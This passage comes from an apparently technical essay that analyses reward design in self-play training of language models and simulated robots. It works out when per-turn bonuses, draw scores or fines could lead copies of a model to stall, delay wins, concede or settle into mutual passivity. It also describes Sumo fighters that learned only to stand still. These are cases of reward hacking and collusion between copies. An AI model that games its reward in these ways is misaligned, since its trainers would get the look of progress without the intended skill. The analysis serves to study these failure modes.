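| June and July 2025 | 2.5 | −1.0 | 3.5 | 175% |
| Tic-Tac-Toe tutorial | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 15% |
| later default settings | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 10% |

### Why so large a bonus need not reward cooperation

In a Colonel Blotto match that lasts all nine rounds, with both copies writing correct moves throughout, each copy collects 22.5 in bonuses at the July values. If we add up everything the two copies receive, the shared part $C$ is 22.5 and the competitive part $Z$ is 1 or −1, so by that measure the match is almost entirely cooperative.

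However, the training rule never uses these totals. UnstableBaselines' *Replay Buffers* describes how the library stores steps in one flat list and samples them individually. The program assigns the game result to every step a player takes in that game, but stores each bonus only with the step that earned it. UnstableBaselines' *REINFORCE* documents the simple policy gradient that the script uses. Its loss weights each step by that step's own advantage, with no sum over later steps. When the program trains on a player's fourth turn, the fifth may be in another batch or already deleted to make room. A move that prolongs the game therefore gets no credit for the bonuses that either copy earns afterwards.

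The documentation leaves a little room for doubt. The function that computes a step's reward receives the player's whole trajectory, so a programmer could write one that uses later steps. Guertler and Cheng describe theirs only as rewarding correct format and valid moves. The documentation may also describe newer code than the July script used, since UnstableBaselines now has a plainer implementation on a separate "legacy" branch. But the July release already split games into steps and applied the rewards in the same order. Guertler and Cheng also explain that REINFORCE needs only individual steps, whereas the A2C algorithm would need whole trajectories.

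The bonuses are therefore separable in training, because neither copy gets credit or blame for the other's bonus. One copy can still make the other's next move harder. But in Colonel Blotto, only the game result, which is zero-sum, gives either copy an incentive to take the other's moves into account.

Once the model has learned the format, normalization removes what remains of the bonus. If every step earns a bonus of 2.5, the mean reward also includes 2.5, and subtracting the mean leaves only the game result. This happens gradually as the model learns. For a rough calculation, suppose that half the steps come from winners and half from losers, that the role averages are zero, and that every step is either fully correct or both malformed and invalid, regardless of who wins.

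| Correct steps | Correct minus incorrect, normalized | Win minus loss, normalized | Credit for a correct step in a lost game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.74 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 90% | 2.41 | 1.38 | −0.45 |
| 99% | 3.31 | 1.89 | −0.91 |
| 100% | — | 2.00 | −1.00 |

Early in training, until about 71% of steps are correct, a correct step gets positive credit even in a lost game. During this period, both copies mainly learn to write legal moves, so their average reward rises without any cooperation. As errors disappear, the weight of winning and losing roughly doubles. In real Colonel Blotto games, the two effects overlap because an invalid move ends the match, but the end point is the same.

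### What would change if the bonuses were summed

If a turn also received credit for the player's later bonuses, a copy could get more reward for losing a long match than for winning a short one. Leaving drawn rounds aside, a Colonel Blotto match that ends 5–0 gives each copy five turns, and one that ends 5–4 gives each nine. At the July values, each copy's bonuses come to 12.5 in the short match and 22.5 in the long one. With the result of the game included, the loser of the long match would get 21.5 and the winner of the short match 13.5.

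A copy leading 4–0 would then benefit from letting its opponent catch up. Conceding four rounds would add 10 to its bonuses and, if each copy were equally likely to win the final round, lower its result by an average of 1. The opponent would also gain 10 in bonuses, as well as a chance of winning. The bonus would have become a coupled term, and neither copy would gain by ending the match early, so the cooperation could be stable until the ninth round, when the copies could earn no more turns and would have reason to compete.

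The library also offers proximal policy optimization, a more elaborate policy gradient method. UnstableBaselines' *PPO* describes it together with a way of estimating advantages that passes later rewards back to earlier turns. The default discount factor is 0.99, so a reward one turn later counts for almost as much as an immediate one. The Tic-Tac-Toe tutorial with the smaller bonuses uses this algorithm and leaves out the role average and the normalization of rewards within each game, although the algorithm normalizes advantages by default.

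In the tutorial, both copies can gain reward from a longer game. The quickest possible win gives the first player three turns and the second two, while a full board gives them five and four. At 0.2 for each correct turn, filling the board earns each copy up to 0.4 more. If we count the game result once, a player who could win gives up 1 by settling for a draw, so the bonus is too small to justify it. With the July values, filling the board in the same tutorial would give each copy 5 more, and a player who could win would get more reward by settling for a draw.

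### A zero-sum prompt for a team game

After training, Guertler and Cheng test the model with a prompt that begins "You are playing a two-player zero-sum game" and asks for valid actions to win. They use the same prompt for all three games, although Codenames has four players and the prisoner's dilemma has three.

The training prompt was probably the same. According to a comment in the test code, Guertler and Cheng copied the exact formatting from UnstableBaselines, and the script uses one template, "qwen3-zs", for every game. The "zs" may stand for "zero-sum", though it is also a common abbreviation for "zero-shot". UnstableBaselines uses the same template for SimpleTak and Kuhn Poker, where the description would be accurate. Guertler and Cheng most likely reused a template for two-player games without changing its first sentence, but this is an inference because the documentation doesn't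 include the template's text.

How wrong the sentence is depends on how the games score their players. In the tests, Guertler and Cheng had the trained model play 16 matches of each game, with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, in all the other seats. They report the average reward of the trained model and of the other players, so we can calculate the average sum of all players' rewards.

| Game | Wins, draws, losses | Trained model | Average of the others | Sum over all players |
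|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codenames | 7, 3, 6 | 0.062 | −0.021 | 0 |
| Colonel Blotto | 4, 3, 9 | −0.312 | 0.312 | 0 |
| Three-player prisoner's dilemma | 13, 2, 1 | 0.750 | −0.438 | about −0.125 |

The Codenames figures are what one would expect if each member of the winning team receives 1 and each member of the losing team receives −1. The four rewards then add up to zero, but teammates always receive the same reward, so between them the competitive part is zero and the whole result is shared. Training on this result rewards a copy for helping its partner, as Codenames requires.

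In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained model's average of 0.75 equals its 13 wins minus its one loss, divided by 16. This suggests that the program rewards players for finishing ahead of the others, regardless of how many points they collected. If so, three copies that always cooperated would tie, just like three that always defected, and their extra points would earn no extra reward. This would remove most of the usual reason to cooperate. The rewards still don't sum to exactly zero. Two players may sometimes tie for last place and both receive −1, but the published averages aren't enough to confirm that.

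The prompt could still affect how the model plays at the start of training, before the rewards change its behavior. A model that took the sentence literally might treat its Codenames partner as an opponent. If the training prompt contained the sentence, it evidently didn't prevent the copies from improving at a team game.

### Game lengths and invalid moves

Guertler and Cheng usually look first at the length of the games and the share of invalid moves. Over the 200 updates, the invalid-move rate fell steadily. The length of the games changed differently in each environment:

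| Game | Length during training | What happens after an invalid move |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | rose steadily | the game ends |
| Codenames | fell to about 12 turns, then rose again | the player's turn is skipped |
| Three-player prisoner's dilemma | always 30 turns | hardly any move is invalid |

As in SPIRAL, fewer invalid moves and closer play would be enough to lengthen the Colonel Blotto matches. The curve would look the same if two copies were prolonging the match to collect bonuses, but this script doesn't reward them for that. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player always has ten turns, so neither can gain extra ones. Guertler and Cheng find that the lack of invalid moves makes this game somewhat harder to train on, perhaps because the model can't win easily through an opponent's mistakes.

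UnstableBaselines attributes the initial fall in the length of Codenames games to the model learning to describe words better. It leaves the later increase unexplained and notes that finding the cause would require reading the games. It calls judging training runs by such trends "essentially tealeaf reading".

Their win rates against a fixed opponent are somewhat more informative. The rate more than doubled in most of the games, but in Codenames it peaked at 45% and then declined towards the end of training. The later test against GPT-4.1 nano also gave the trained model a GPT-4.1 nano teammate, so it was a small example of cross-play. If the copies had developed clues that only they understood, they could have improved together while doing worse with such a teammate. This could explain the late decline if the evaluations during training also used an outside teammate, but a general loss of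 skill would explain it equally well. Having two trained copies play as a team against the same opponents would help to distinguish between these explanations.

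## MARSHAL: bonuses that accumulate with every turn

UnstableBaselines credits each bonus only to the turn that earned it. MARSHAL credits a turn with everything the player receives from then until the end of the game, so a move that prolongs the game also gets credit for the bonuses that follow. Yuan, Xu and colleagues released the system in *MARS* (October 2025) and renamed it MARSHAL when they revised the paper.

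Yuan and colleagues train Qwen3-4B, an instruction-tuned model, in self-play on Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn Poker and Mini Hanabi. Mini Hanabi is a cooperative card game with eight cards in two colours. Each player sees the other's cards but not their own, and the two must play cards in the right order with the help of a few hints. They train one specialist model for each game and a generalist on all three. Each model gets 200 updates, each using 128 trajectories per game, where a trajectory is one player's side of a match.

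### What a turn pays

The reward has three parts:

| Part | Payment |
|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe result | 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, then doubled |
| Kuhn Poker result | chips won or lost, at most 2 |
| Mini Hanabi result | 1 to both copies for each card played correctly, at most 4 |
| Format | 0.05 for a valid answer; −10 for an invalid one, which ends the game |
| Length | up to 0.5 per turn, depending on the number of tokens |

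For an answer of $l$ tokens, the length term is

$$r_{\text{length}} = 0.5 \cdot \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{l - 11}{2037}\right)$$

As printed, this formula is a bonus for short answers, though Yuan and colleagues call it a penalty for verbosity. It is never negative, starting at 0.5 for an answer of 11 tokens, the shortest that satisfies the required format, and falling to zero at 2,048 tokens. Subtracting it would penalize the shortest answers most, the opposite of the stated aim.

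A true penalty that starts at zero and grows to 0.5 would give the same incentive within a turn, because the two versions always differ by 0.5. That difference matters when the program adds up rewards over several turns. With the bonus, every additional turn adds at least 0.05 to the total. With the penalty, a turn of 1,000 tokens would subtract 0.19 after the format bonus, and both copies would benefit from ending the game sooner. The paper's experiments with the length term can't distinguish the two versions, since either would shorten the answers. Only the released training code can show which sign was used. The calculations below follow the printed formula.

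A Tic-Tac-Toe win is most likely worth 2, though the paper is also slightly unclear about this. Yuan and colleagues write that they double the result to bring the maximum reward in every game to 4, but doubling the 1 for a win gives only 2. The numbers fit if 4 is the distance between the worst and best results, which would be −2 and 2 in Tic-Tac-Toe and Kuhn Poker, and 0 and 4 in Mini Hanabi. The paper gives no number for a draw, but its games are built on OpenSpiel, a library whose Tic-Tac-Toe gives both players 0 for a draw.

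According to the prompts for the two competitive games, an invalid answer loses the game immediately. Yuan and colleagues don't state what the opponent receives. If the copy at fault in Tic-Tac-Toe gets −10 and the other gets 2, the shared part of the reward is −4. If the other gets nothing, it is −5. Either way, as in UnstableBaselines, the average reward rises as errors disappear. In Mini Hanabi, an invalid answer also makes both copies lose the points they have already earned, so each copy benefits directly from the other's correct formatting.

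### Credit for the rest of the game

MARSHAL modifies Group-Relative Policy Optimization, a policy gradient method that compares each reward with the average of a group of attempts. For a player who takes $K$ turns, with reward $r_k$ on turn $k$, the credit for that turn is

$$A_k = (r_k + r_{k+1} + \dots + r_K) - b$$

The sum in brackets is the undiscounted return from turn $k$ onward, and $b$ is the average of all such returns for that role. Unlike UnstableBaselines, the published rule doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a bonus of 0.5 is worth a quarter as much as a win throughout training.

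The rule suits Mini Hanabi, where a hint earns no points itself but may let the partner play the right card, which gives both copies a point. Because the hint gets credit for that later point, training can teach the copies to help each other. Yuan and colleagues compared this with SPIRAL's method, which gives every turn in a game the same credit. After training on the same three games, the model trained with SPIRAL's method scored 24.9% of the maximum in Mini Hanabi, and the model trained with MARSHAL scored 54.3%. Before training, the model scored 30%.

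The same sum also gives credit for prolonging the game. Crediting every turn with the player's total reward instead wouldn't remove this effect, because that total also includes the later bonuses.

The paper gives two values for the parameter $\lambda$. Its text describes the rule as equivalent to a standard estimator with $\lambda$ set to 1, which counts later rewards in full, but its list of settings gives 0.95. The conference slides, *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), also give 1. If the program applied 0.95 once per turn, later bonuses would count slightly less.

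### Stalling in Tic-Tac-Toe

At the largest bonus, 0.55 per turn, a first player who wins as quickly as possible receives 2 + 3 × 0.55 = 3.65 over three turns, and the second player receives −2 + 2 × 0.55 = −0.90 over two. If the board fills, the first player takes five turns and the second takes four. The table shows the same calculation for longer answers, including answers of 1,700 tokens, the average that Yuan and colleagues report for their Tic-Tac-Toe specialist.

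| Tokens per answer | Bonus per turn | Five-move win: first, second | Both together | Full-board draw: first, second | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.55 | 3.65, −0.90 | 2.75 | 2.75, 2.20 | 4.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 2.93, −1.38 | 1.55 | 1.55, 1.24 | 2.79 |
| 1,700 | 0.135 | 2.41, −1.73 | 0.68 | 0.68, 0.54 | 1.22 |

The two copies together receive 80% more from a full-board draw than from the quickest win, whatever the bonus. But in every row of the table, a copy that can win earns more by winning, because giving up the win lowers its reward by 2 and the two additional turns add at most 1.10.

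The pair gains from the length of the game, not from the draw. If the first player wins on the ninth move, the two copies also receive a total of 4.95 at the largest bonus, of which the winner gets 4.75. A copy with a winning position therefore does best by winning as late as possible.

Sometimes it can do this without risk. Suppose the first player holds the two top corners, with the square between them empty, and the second player holds the bottom right corner and the bottom middle square. The first player can win at once, or it can take the bottom left corner, which blocks the second player's only threat and leaves three squares that would complete a line. The second player can block only one of them, so the first player wins on its next turn. At the largest bonus, winning at once gives the first player a return of 2.55 from that turn onward, and waiting gives it 3.10. The second player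 also receives 0.55 more if the first player waits. If answers are 1,000 tokens long, each copy gains about 0.31 from the delay.

The winner would delay to collect its own bonus, even if the loser received nothing for the extra turn, though from outside it would look like the winner was sparing its opponent. The delay raises both rewards, and neither copy can do better by refusing it, but it requires no help from the loser.

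Whether a riskier delay is worthwhile does depend on the other copy. A player who can win on its third turn might play on until the board is full, hoping to win at the end and drawing otherwise. With a bonus of $e$ per turn, this increases its expected reward if the chance of still winning is greater than $1 - e$. This threshold is 45% at the largest bonus, 69% at 1,000 tokens and about 87% at 1,700. The other copy could make the delay safe by leaving the winning square open, and both would then collect more bonuses. But it can gain 2 by blocking the square and forcing a draw, and it receives the same bonuses for the full board, so this cooperation is unstable for the same reason as in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

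### What limits the incentive to delay

Each extra turn also gives a copy another chance to make an invalid answer, which carries a penalty of 10 and forfeits the win. If a copy's answers are invalid with probability $q$, delaying a certain win by one turn increases its expected reward only if $q$ is below $e/(12 + e)$. This threshold is 4.4% at the largest bonus, 2.5% at 1,000 tokens and 1.1% at 1,700. Yuan and colleagues don't publish an error rate for Tic-Tac-Toe, but they report that the Tic-Tac-Toe specialist lost 9.6% of its Mini Hanabi games because an answer was too long. If those games lasted six turns, that would be about 1.7% per turn. At that rate, a delay would still increase the expected reward with answers of 1,000 tokens, but not with answers of 1,700.

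The printed training objective adds a second limit by averaging over the turns in a trajectory, so each turn counts for a third in a three-turn game and a quarter in a four-turn game. In the example above, the credit becomes $(2.55 - b)/3$ for winning at once and $(3.10 - b)/4$ for waiting, where $b$ is the role average. Waiting gets more credit only if $b$ is above 0.90. For a general bonus $e$, the condition is $b > 2 - 2e$.

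If most games were full-board draws, the first player's role average would be $3e$:

| Bonus per turn | Role average needed for waiting to get more credit | Role average if all games are full-board draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.65 |
| 0.31 | 1.38 | 0.93 |
| 0.135 | 1.73 | 0.41 |

Under these assumptions, training would favour the delay only when answers are very short. A first player who often wins would have a higher average and could then learn to delay with longer answers too. If the code follows the printed objective, the incentive to stall is therefore weaker than it appears from the reward formula alone.

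A training program can also penalize delay. *Divide-Fuse-Conquer* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) trains a 32-billion-parameter model on 18 TextArena games and divides the reward for a win by the number of steps. A win in three steps earns 0.33 and a win in four earns 0.25, so the extra step lowers the winner's reward by 0.08. A loss still earns −1 and a draw earns 0. If copies of the model occupy both seats, the shared part of the reward is therefore negative in every game with a winner and zero in a draw. If two copies are in an even position and each is equally likely to win or lose in three steps, each expects −0.33, and both would do better by drawing. Dividing the reward removes the gain from delaying a win but gives the copies a new common interest in having no winner.

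### Kuhn Poker: one copy gets the additional turn

Kuhn Poker is too short for much stalling. The second player always gets exactly one turn. The first player also gets one, unless it checks and the second player bets, in which case it takes a second turn to answer the bet.

| Play | Turns of the first player | Turns of the second player |
|---|---|---|
| check, check | 1 | 1 |
| bet, then fold or call | 1 | 1 |
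| check, bet, then fold or call | 2 | 1 |

When the second player bets after a check, it gives the first player a bonus of up to 0.55 and receives no additional bonus itself. Training ignores this kind of coupled term because the second player has no reason to bet more often than its cards justify, and it loses chips on a bad bet.

The first player, however, has a reason to check. An opponent using the standard equilibrium strategy bets after a check whenever it holds the king, and a third of the time when it holds the jack. Averaged over all deals, the opponent bets after 4/9 of checks. Checking is then worth an additional 0.24 at the largest bonus, 0.14 with answers of 1,000 tokens and 0.06 with answers of 1,700. These amounts are large for this game, where the first player loses an average of only 1/18 of a chip, or about 0.06, when both sides play perfectly.

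Even so, the bonus doesn't necessarily make the model play worse. The first player in Kuhn Poker has many equilibrium strategies, including one in which it always checks on its first turn. A model that learned to do this for the bonus could still be playing an equilibrium strategy, so its results against an equilibrium opponent couldn't reveal the habit.

### Results against outside opponents

Yuan and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 games in each setting. In Tic-Tac-Toe, the opponents use Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates moves by simulating many continuations. The weaker runs 100 simulations and the stronger 1,000. In Kuhn Poker, the opponent plays an exact equilibrium strategy. In Mini Hanabi, the model plays with a copy of itself. The table gives the average result without bonuses, rounded to two decimals, with the first seat before the slash and the second seat after it.

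| Model | Tic-Tac-Toe, weaker search | Tic-Tac-Toe, stronger search | Kuhn Poker | Mini Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 0.40 / −0.63 | −0.37 / −0.69 | −0.15 / −0.14 | 1.20 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe specialist | 0.51 / −0.36 | −0.28 / −0.38 | −0.12 / −0.14 | 2.02 |
| Kuhn Poker specialist | 0.40 / −0.49 | −0.39 / −0.54 | −0.11 / −0.10 | 1.80 |
| Mini Hanabi specialist | 0.44 / −0.64 | −0.35 / −0.70 | −0.12 / −0.13 | 2.22 |
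| generalist | 0.54 / −0.42 | −0.30 / −0.45 | −0.11 / −0.14 | 2.17 |

In Tic-Tac-Toe, the generalist improved most clearly when playing second, where its result against the weaker search rose by 0.21. With 1,000 games per seat, the standard error is about 0.03, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The model is still far from perfect play, which would never lose.

The Kuhn Poker results are much less certain. The stakes vary more, so the standard error is about 0.04 chips, roughly the size of the largest improvement in the table. The specialist may have learned to play better, but 1,000 games are too few to tell.

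In Mini Hanabi, the specialist's score nearly doubled. As in Codenames, the copies could have developed conventions that work only between themselves, and we can't tell without cross-play. Against outside opponents in Tic-Tac-Toe, the specialist's results stayed close to those of the untrained model, so learning to cooperate did not noticeably weaken it there. Yuan and colleagues don't report whether it played differently against its own copy.

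The paper's headline results come from teams and debates in which the trained models answer mathematics and science questions. The generalist's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose by ten percentage points in a team of models, which is three more correct answers out of 30.

### Evidence on stalling

Yuan and colleagues report neither game lengths nor the number of draws, the two most obvious signs of stalling. The closest evidence is an experiment in which they trained Tic-Tac-Toe specialists with different weights on the length term. The third column gives the total bonus for a turn of average length, calculated from the printed formula. The Tic-Tac-Toe score covers both seats against the weaker search and ranges from 0 (all losses) to 100 (all wins).

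| Weight | Average tokens | Bonus per turn | Tic-Tac-Toe score | Mini Hanabi score | Mini Hanabi games lost to overlong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,954 | 0.05 | 54.65 | 38.18 | 20.4% |
| 0.5 | 1,700 | 0.135 | 53.70 | 50.48 | 9.6% |
| 1.0 | 1,657 | 0.24 | 54.90 | 47.53 | 7.7% |

The Tic-Tac-Toe score stayed the same from the first row to the last to within about one point, roughly the standard error. It should have fallen if larger bonuses had taught the copies to pass up wins and they had carried that habit over to outside opponents. The result is modest evidence against stalling that loses wins, but not against stalling that only delays them, since a win counts the same on the fifth move as on the ninth.

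The length term improved Mini Hanabi scores, partly by preventing overlong answers. If games with overlong answers scored zero, as the rules imply, leaving them out reduces the gap between the first two rows from 12.3 points to about 7.9, which means roughly a third of the improvement came from finishing more games.

Several features of the training make a strong stalling habit unlikely. The answers stayed long, which kept the bonus small, and the program penalised the model for departing from its original behaviour. The prompts include instructions to win and to keep reasoning concise, but don't mention the bonus for additional turns, so the model could discover it only by trial and error. To check whether it did, one could measure how often a copy with a winning move makes a different move, and whether this becomes more common during training.

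## Draws: when both copies are paid or fined for a tie

MARSHAL's bonuses build a common interest turn by turn. The score for a draw can create one in a single step, because both players receive it. Suppose each player scores 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and $d$ for a draw. The shared part of the reward, $C$, is $d$ after a draw and zero after any other result. The competitive part, $Z$, is zero after a draw and 1 or −1 otherwise. The game is zero-sum if $d = 0$, as in SPIRAL. A positive $d$ is a bonus for drawing, and a negative $d$ is a penalty.

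The sign of the number in the code can mislead, because what counts is how a draw compares with the average of a win and a loss. Take a contest that gives 3 points for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Nobody ever gets a negative score, but the players collect 3 points between them when somebody wins and only 2 when they draw. If a win, a draw and a loss earn $W$, $D$ and $L$, we can shift and stretch the scale until a win is 1 and a loss is −1. The draw then becomes

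$$d = \frac{2D - W - L}{W - L}.$$

In this contest $d$ is −1/3, so it fines draws. The rescaling changes the size of the training updates but not their expected direction.

### When training leads to draws

In an example game, each copy either plays safe or attacks. Two safe players always draw, and two attackers each win half the time. When an attacker meets a safe player, the attacker's expected reward is $t$ and the safe player's is $-t$. If the attacker wins 70% of these games and loses the rest, $t$ is 0.4.

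| Player 0, player 1 | Expected rewards | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe, safe | d, d | 0 | d |
| safe, attack | −t, t | −t | 0 |
| attack, safe | t, −t | t | 0 |
| attack, attack | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

When $d$ is positive, the pair does best if both copies play safe. But a copy that switches to attacking gets an average of $t$ instead of $d$, so mutual safety is stable only if $d$ is at least $t$.

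Even then, the copies may never get there. Let player 0 play safe with probability $s_0$ and player 1 with probability $s_1$. Their expected rewards are

$$J_0 = d\,s_0 s_1 + t\,(s_1 - s_0), \qquad J_1 = d\,s_0 s_1 + t\,(s_0 - s_1).$$

Player 0's reward changes with $s_0$ at the rate $d\,s_1 - t$, and player 1's changes with $s_1$ at the rate $d\,s_0 - t$. Because the copies share weights, both probabilities equal some $s$, and the slope of the self-play update is

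$$2(sd - t).$$

The shared part contributes $2sd$ and the competitive part contributes $-2t$. Playing safe earns the bonus only if the other copy plays safe too, so the shared part grows with $s$ while the competitive part stays the same. Training makes safe play more common only if $s$ is already above $t/d$, which is possible only if $d$ exceeds $t$.

| Draw bonus d | Attacker's edge t | Safe play must exceed | Slope at s = 0.5 | Slope at s = 0.9 |
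|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | never enough | −0.70 | −0.62 |

With a bonus of 0.5, the starting point decides the result. A model that begins by playing safe half the time learns to attack and ends with an average reward of 0, when it could have had 0.5. With a bonus of 0.1, every starting point leads to attacking, as in the prisoner's dilemma. To pull in a model that starts at one half, the bonus would have to be above 0.8, which makes a draw worth nearly as much as a win. (Someone who reasoned superrationally would play safe for any positive bonus.)

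In real games, safe players sometimes lose to each other and attackers sometimes draw. The only change to the calculation is that $s$ becomes the amount by which switching from attack to safety raises the chance of a draw, given how the other copy currently plays. If either player can force a draw alone, the threshold disappears, because forcing the draw carries no risk of losing and even a tiny bonus makes that choice more common.

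Attacking can also be a mistake, in which case $t$ is negative and the slope is positive even without a bonus. This is why two good Tic-Tac-Toe players draw, and it makes a high draw rate hard to interpret.

### How language-model systems score a draw

Explicit draw bonuses seem to be rare in language-model self-play, if they exist at all. SPIRAL scores a draw as 0, and MARSHAL (Yuan and colleagues) most likely does too. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses a language model to write new two-player games and then trains other models on them by self-play, also scores a draw as 0. *LLM-Gomoku* (2025), in which one model chooses strategies for both sides of the board game Gomoku, describes rewards of 10 for a win, −10 for a loss and 0 for a draw. These four systems are too few to rule out draw bonuses elsewhere.

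The nearest thing to one is the reward in Divide-Fuse-Conquer, where a win in $n$ steps earns $1/n$, a loss −1 and a draw 0. On the rescaled measure, this comes to

$$d = \frac{n - 1}{n + 1},$$

or 0.5 if wins take three steps and 0.67 if they take five. A three-step game in which the attacker has an edge of 0.4 is therefore the first row of the table above, with the same threshold of 0.8.

To prevent collapse, Zhang and colleagues also randomly discard half of the "negative samples", which weakens this bonus. If these samples are the lost games, a loss counts on average for only −0.5, and $d$ falls to about 0.2 for three-step wins, which is too little to make safe play stable against an edge of 0.4. Both figures are rough, because the training algorithm also compares each reward with the average of its group, and they matter for cooperation only if the opponent is a copy of the model.

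The same formula covers any reward that penalizes a loss more than it rewards a win. If the penalty for a loss is twice the reward for a win, $d$ is 1/3. An undated Stanford student project, *MiniHedgemony Asymmetric Reward Structures in Self Play Wargames*, offers a little evidence that this can matter. Rewards with loss aversion or a penalty for acting led to passive play and many timeouts. However, the players were small neural networks rather than language models, and a penalty for acting would encourage passivity even without an incentive to draw.

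### More draws without a bonus

SPIRAL's published win rates leave out draws, but Li and colleagues train models on the same three games and record how often they end in a draw. Each model first learns from games played by a larger model and then trains by self-play for 200 steps. The table compares the first 20 steps with the last 20. All these runs use SPIRAL's role-specific baseline.

| Model | Draws on SPIRAL's games | Draws on GameSmith's games |
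|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 7.1% → 25.0% | 5.7% → 10.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 9.5% → 30.7% | 4.2% → 15.2% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 12.7% → 29.4% | 3.4% → 10.8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 9.9% → 30.7% | 3.0% → 12.5% |

The draw rate on SPIRAL's games more than doubled for every model, although a draw earned nothing. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model learning a small, fixed set of games well enough to draw them. The size of the increase fits that explanation. If the program played the three games equally often and nearly all the draws came from Tic-Tac-Toe, between 75% and 92% of Tic-Tac-Toe games were draws by the end. The games in GameSmith's own collection are harder to draw, partly because Li and colleagues admit a new game only if at least a quarter of the matches between two simple reference programs have a winner.

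A draw worth 0 can still affect training, because the program subtracts each seat's average reward as a baseline. Suppose the first seat averages 0.25 and the second −0.25. After a draw, the first seat's moves get a credit of −0.25 and the second seat's get 0.25, so the credits still sum to zero. Training therefore discourages the stronger seat from drawing and encourages the weaker one to draw. This is ordinary competition, since a draw is better than the weaker side's usual result.

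A model can also draw consistently against an opponent that isn't its copy. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, that was trained on single board positions instead of through self-play. It drew all 16 of its complete games against an unrelated commercial model. The untrained version drew none against that opponent and forfeited 121 of its 160 games overall through illegal or unreadable moves. Some of the 16 draws may be repeats of the same game, but the two models had never trained together, so they couldn't have learned in training to draw with each other.

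To tell whether a draw bonus caused a rise in the draw rate, one would therefore need to compare the rise with that under the same training at $d = 0$. On SPIRAL's games, one should expect a rise from about 10% to 30% without any bonus.

### Fines for a tie

A fine gives the copies the opposite common interest, because their combined reward is higher when either one wins than when they draw. If a game is heading for a draw, one copy can give up so that the other wins. The table shows how much reward the copy that gives up loses and how much the other gains.

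| Score for a draw | Cost of conceding | Gain to the other copy | Change for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | +1 |
| −1 | 0 | 2 | +2 |

The last row seems to encourage cooperation, since conceding scores no worse than a draw and gives the other copy a full win. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) used this scoring in a well-known paper, *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, which trained simulated robots, either humanoids or four-legged "ants", to compete with one another. In Sumo, each fighter tries to knock the other down or push it out of a ring. The winner gets 1,000, the loser gets −1,000, and both get −1,000 for a draw. In Run to Goal, each player races to reach a goal behind the other, and both also get −1,000 if neither arrives.

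To see whether training would teach the copies to concede, suppose a match is about to end in a draw and each copy gives up with probability $q$. If both give up at once, the match is still a draw. In units of 1,000, player 0's expected reward is

$$J_0 = -1 + 2q_1(1 - q_0),$$

because it avoids a score of −1 only when player 1 concedes and it does not. With $q_0 = q_1 = q$, the shared part of the reward contributes $2 - 4q$ to the slope and the competitive part contributes −2. The total is $-4q$. When neither copy ever concedes, the slope is zero, so training does nothing to start the habit. Once conceding happens at all, it has a cost after all, because a copy that gives up misses the games in which its opponent would have given up first. Training then makes conceding rarer.

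A habit that depends on which player a copy is would be harder to remove. If player 0 always concedes and player 1 never does, player 0 gets −1 whatever it does, so it gains nothing by resisting. Training doesn't lead the copies from mutual refusal to this arrangement, but it wouldn't undo the arrangement if random changes in the weights produced it.

Bansal and colleagues also sampled the opponent's weights at random from earlier versions of the fighter instead of always using the latest, which makes any joint habit harder to learn. In the game of safe play and attack, the $s$ that matters for the learner is the average over those older opponents. Suppose $d$ is 0.5 and $t$ is 0.4, and the current model plays safe 90% of the time while the earlier versions averaged 60%. Each seat's slope is 0.05 against the current copy, toward more safe play, but −0.10 against the older versions, toward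 attack.

They adopted this method for a different reason. Training against the newest opponent was unstable and produced weaker fighters. In humanoid Sumo, fighters trained only against the latest version won 25% of their matches against fighters trained in other ways. Those trained against versions from the more recent half of training won 63%.

The published win rates also show that many matches still ended in draws, even though the fine for a draw was as large as the penalty for losing. Subtracting both sides' win rates from 100% for each pair of training methods gives draw rates of 8% to 28% in humanoid Sumo and 18% to 29% in ant Sumo. The fighters in these matches came from separate training runs, so the figures don't measure how often a fighter drew with its own copy.

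### A bonus for standing still

The same experiments contain a clearer example of fighters that stopped fighting. A random fighter almost never wins at Sumo, so Bansal and colleagues began by giving small rewards at every step for staying upright and near the centre of the ring. They normally reduced these rewards to zero, so that only the result counted for most of the training. In one comparison they kept the rewards throughout, and the Sumo fighters learned only to stand and move towards the centre.

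We can estimate whether the pair gained from that overall. A humanoid received 5 for each step it stayed on its feet, and a discount factor of 0.995 made each later step count slightly less. We leave out the terms for movement and for distance from the centre, and assume a match lasts at most 500 steps, the limit in a separate balance test by Bansal and colleagues.

| What the fighter does | Discounted reward |
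|---|---|
| stands until time runs out and takes the fine | about 837 |
| wins after 100 steps | about 1,000 |
| loses after 100 steps | about −212 |
| fights with an even chance of winning | about 394 |

Under these assumptions, two fighters who leave each other alone earn more than twice the expected reward of an even fight, despite the penalty for drawing. Neither gains by attacking unless it would win more than about 87% of the time. The bonus for standing is a coupled term, since each fighter can knock the other over. Whether fighting is worthwhile also depends on the length of the match. With a limit of 200 steps, standing would earn only about 266, and fighting would give a higher expected reward.

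Bansal and colleagues explain the passivity more simply, as fighters optimising one component of their reward, and their tests fit this. Fighters whose bonus had faded out beat the passive ones by a wide margin, although a truce only between copies would have left the passive fighters free to fight these outside opponents. A general habit of standing still is enough to explain the results, and its benefit to both copies may not have contributed.

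### Adversarial Taboo: a fine created by the training data

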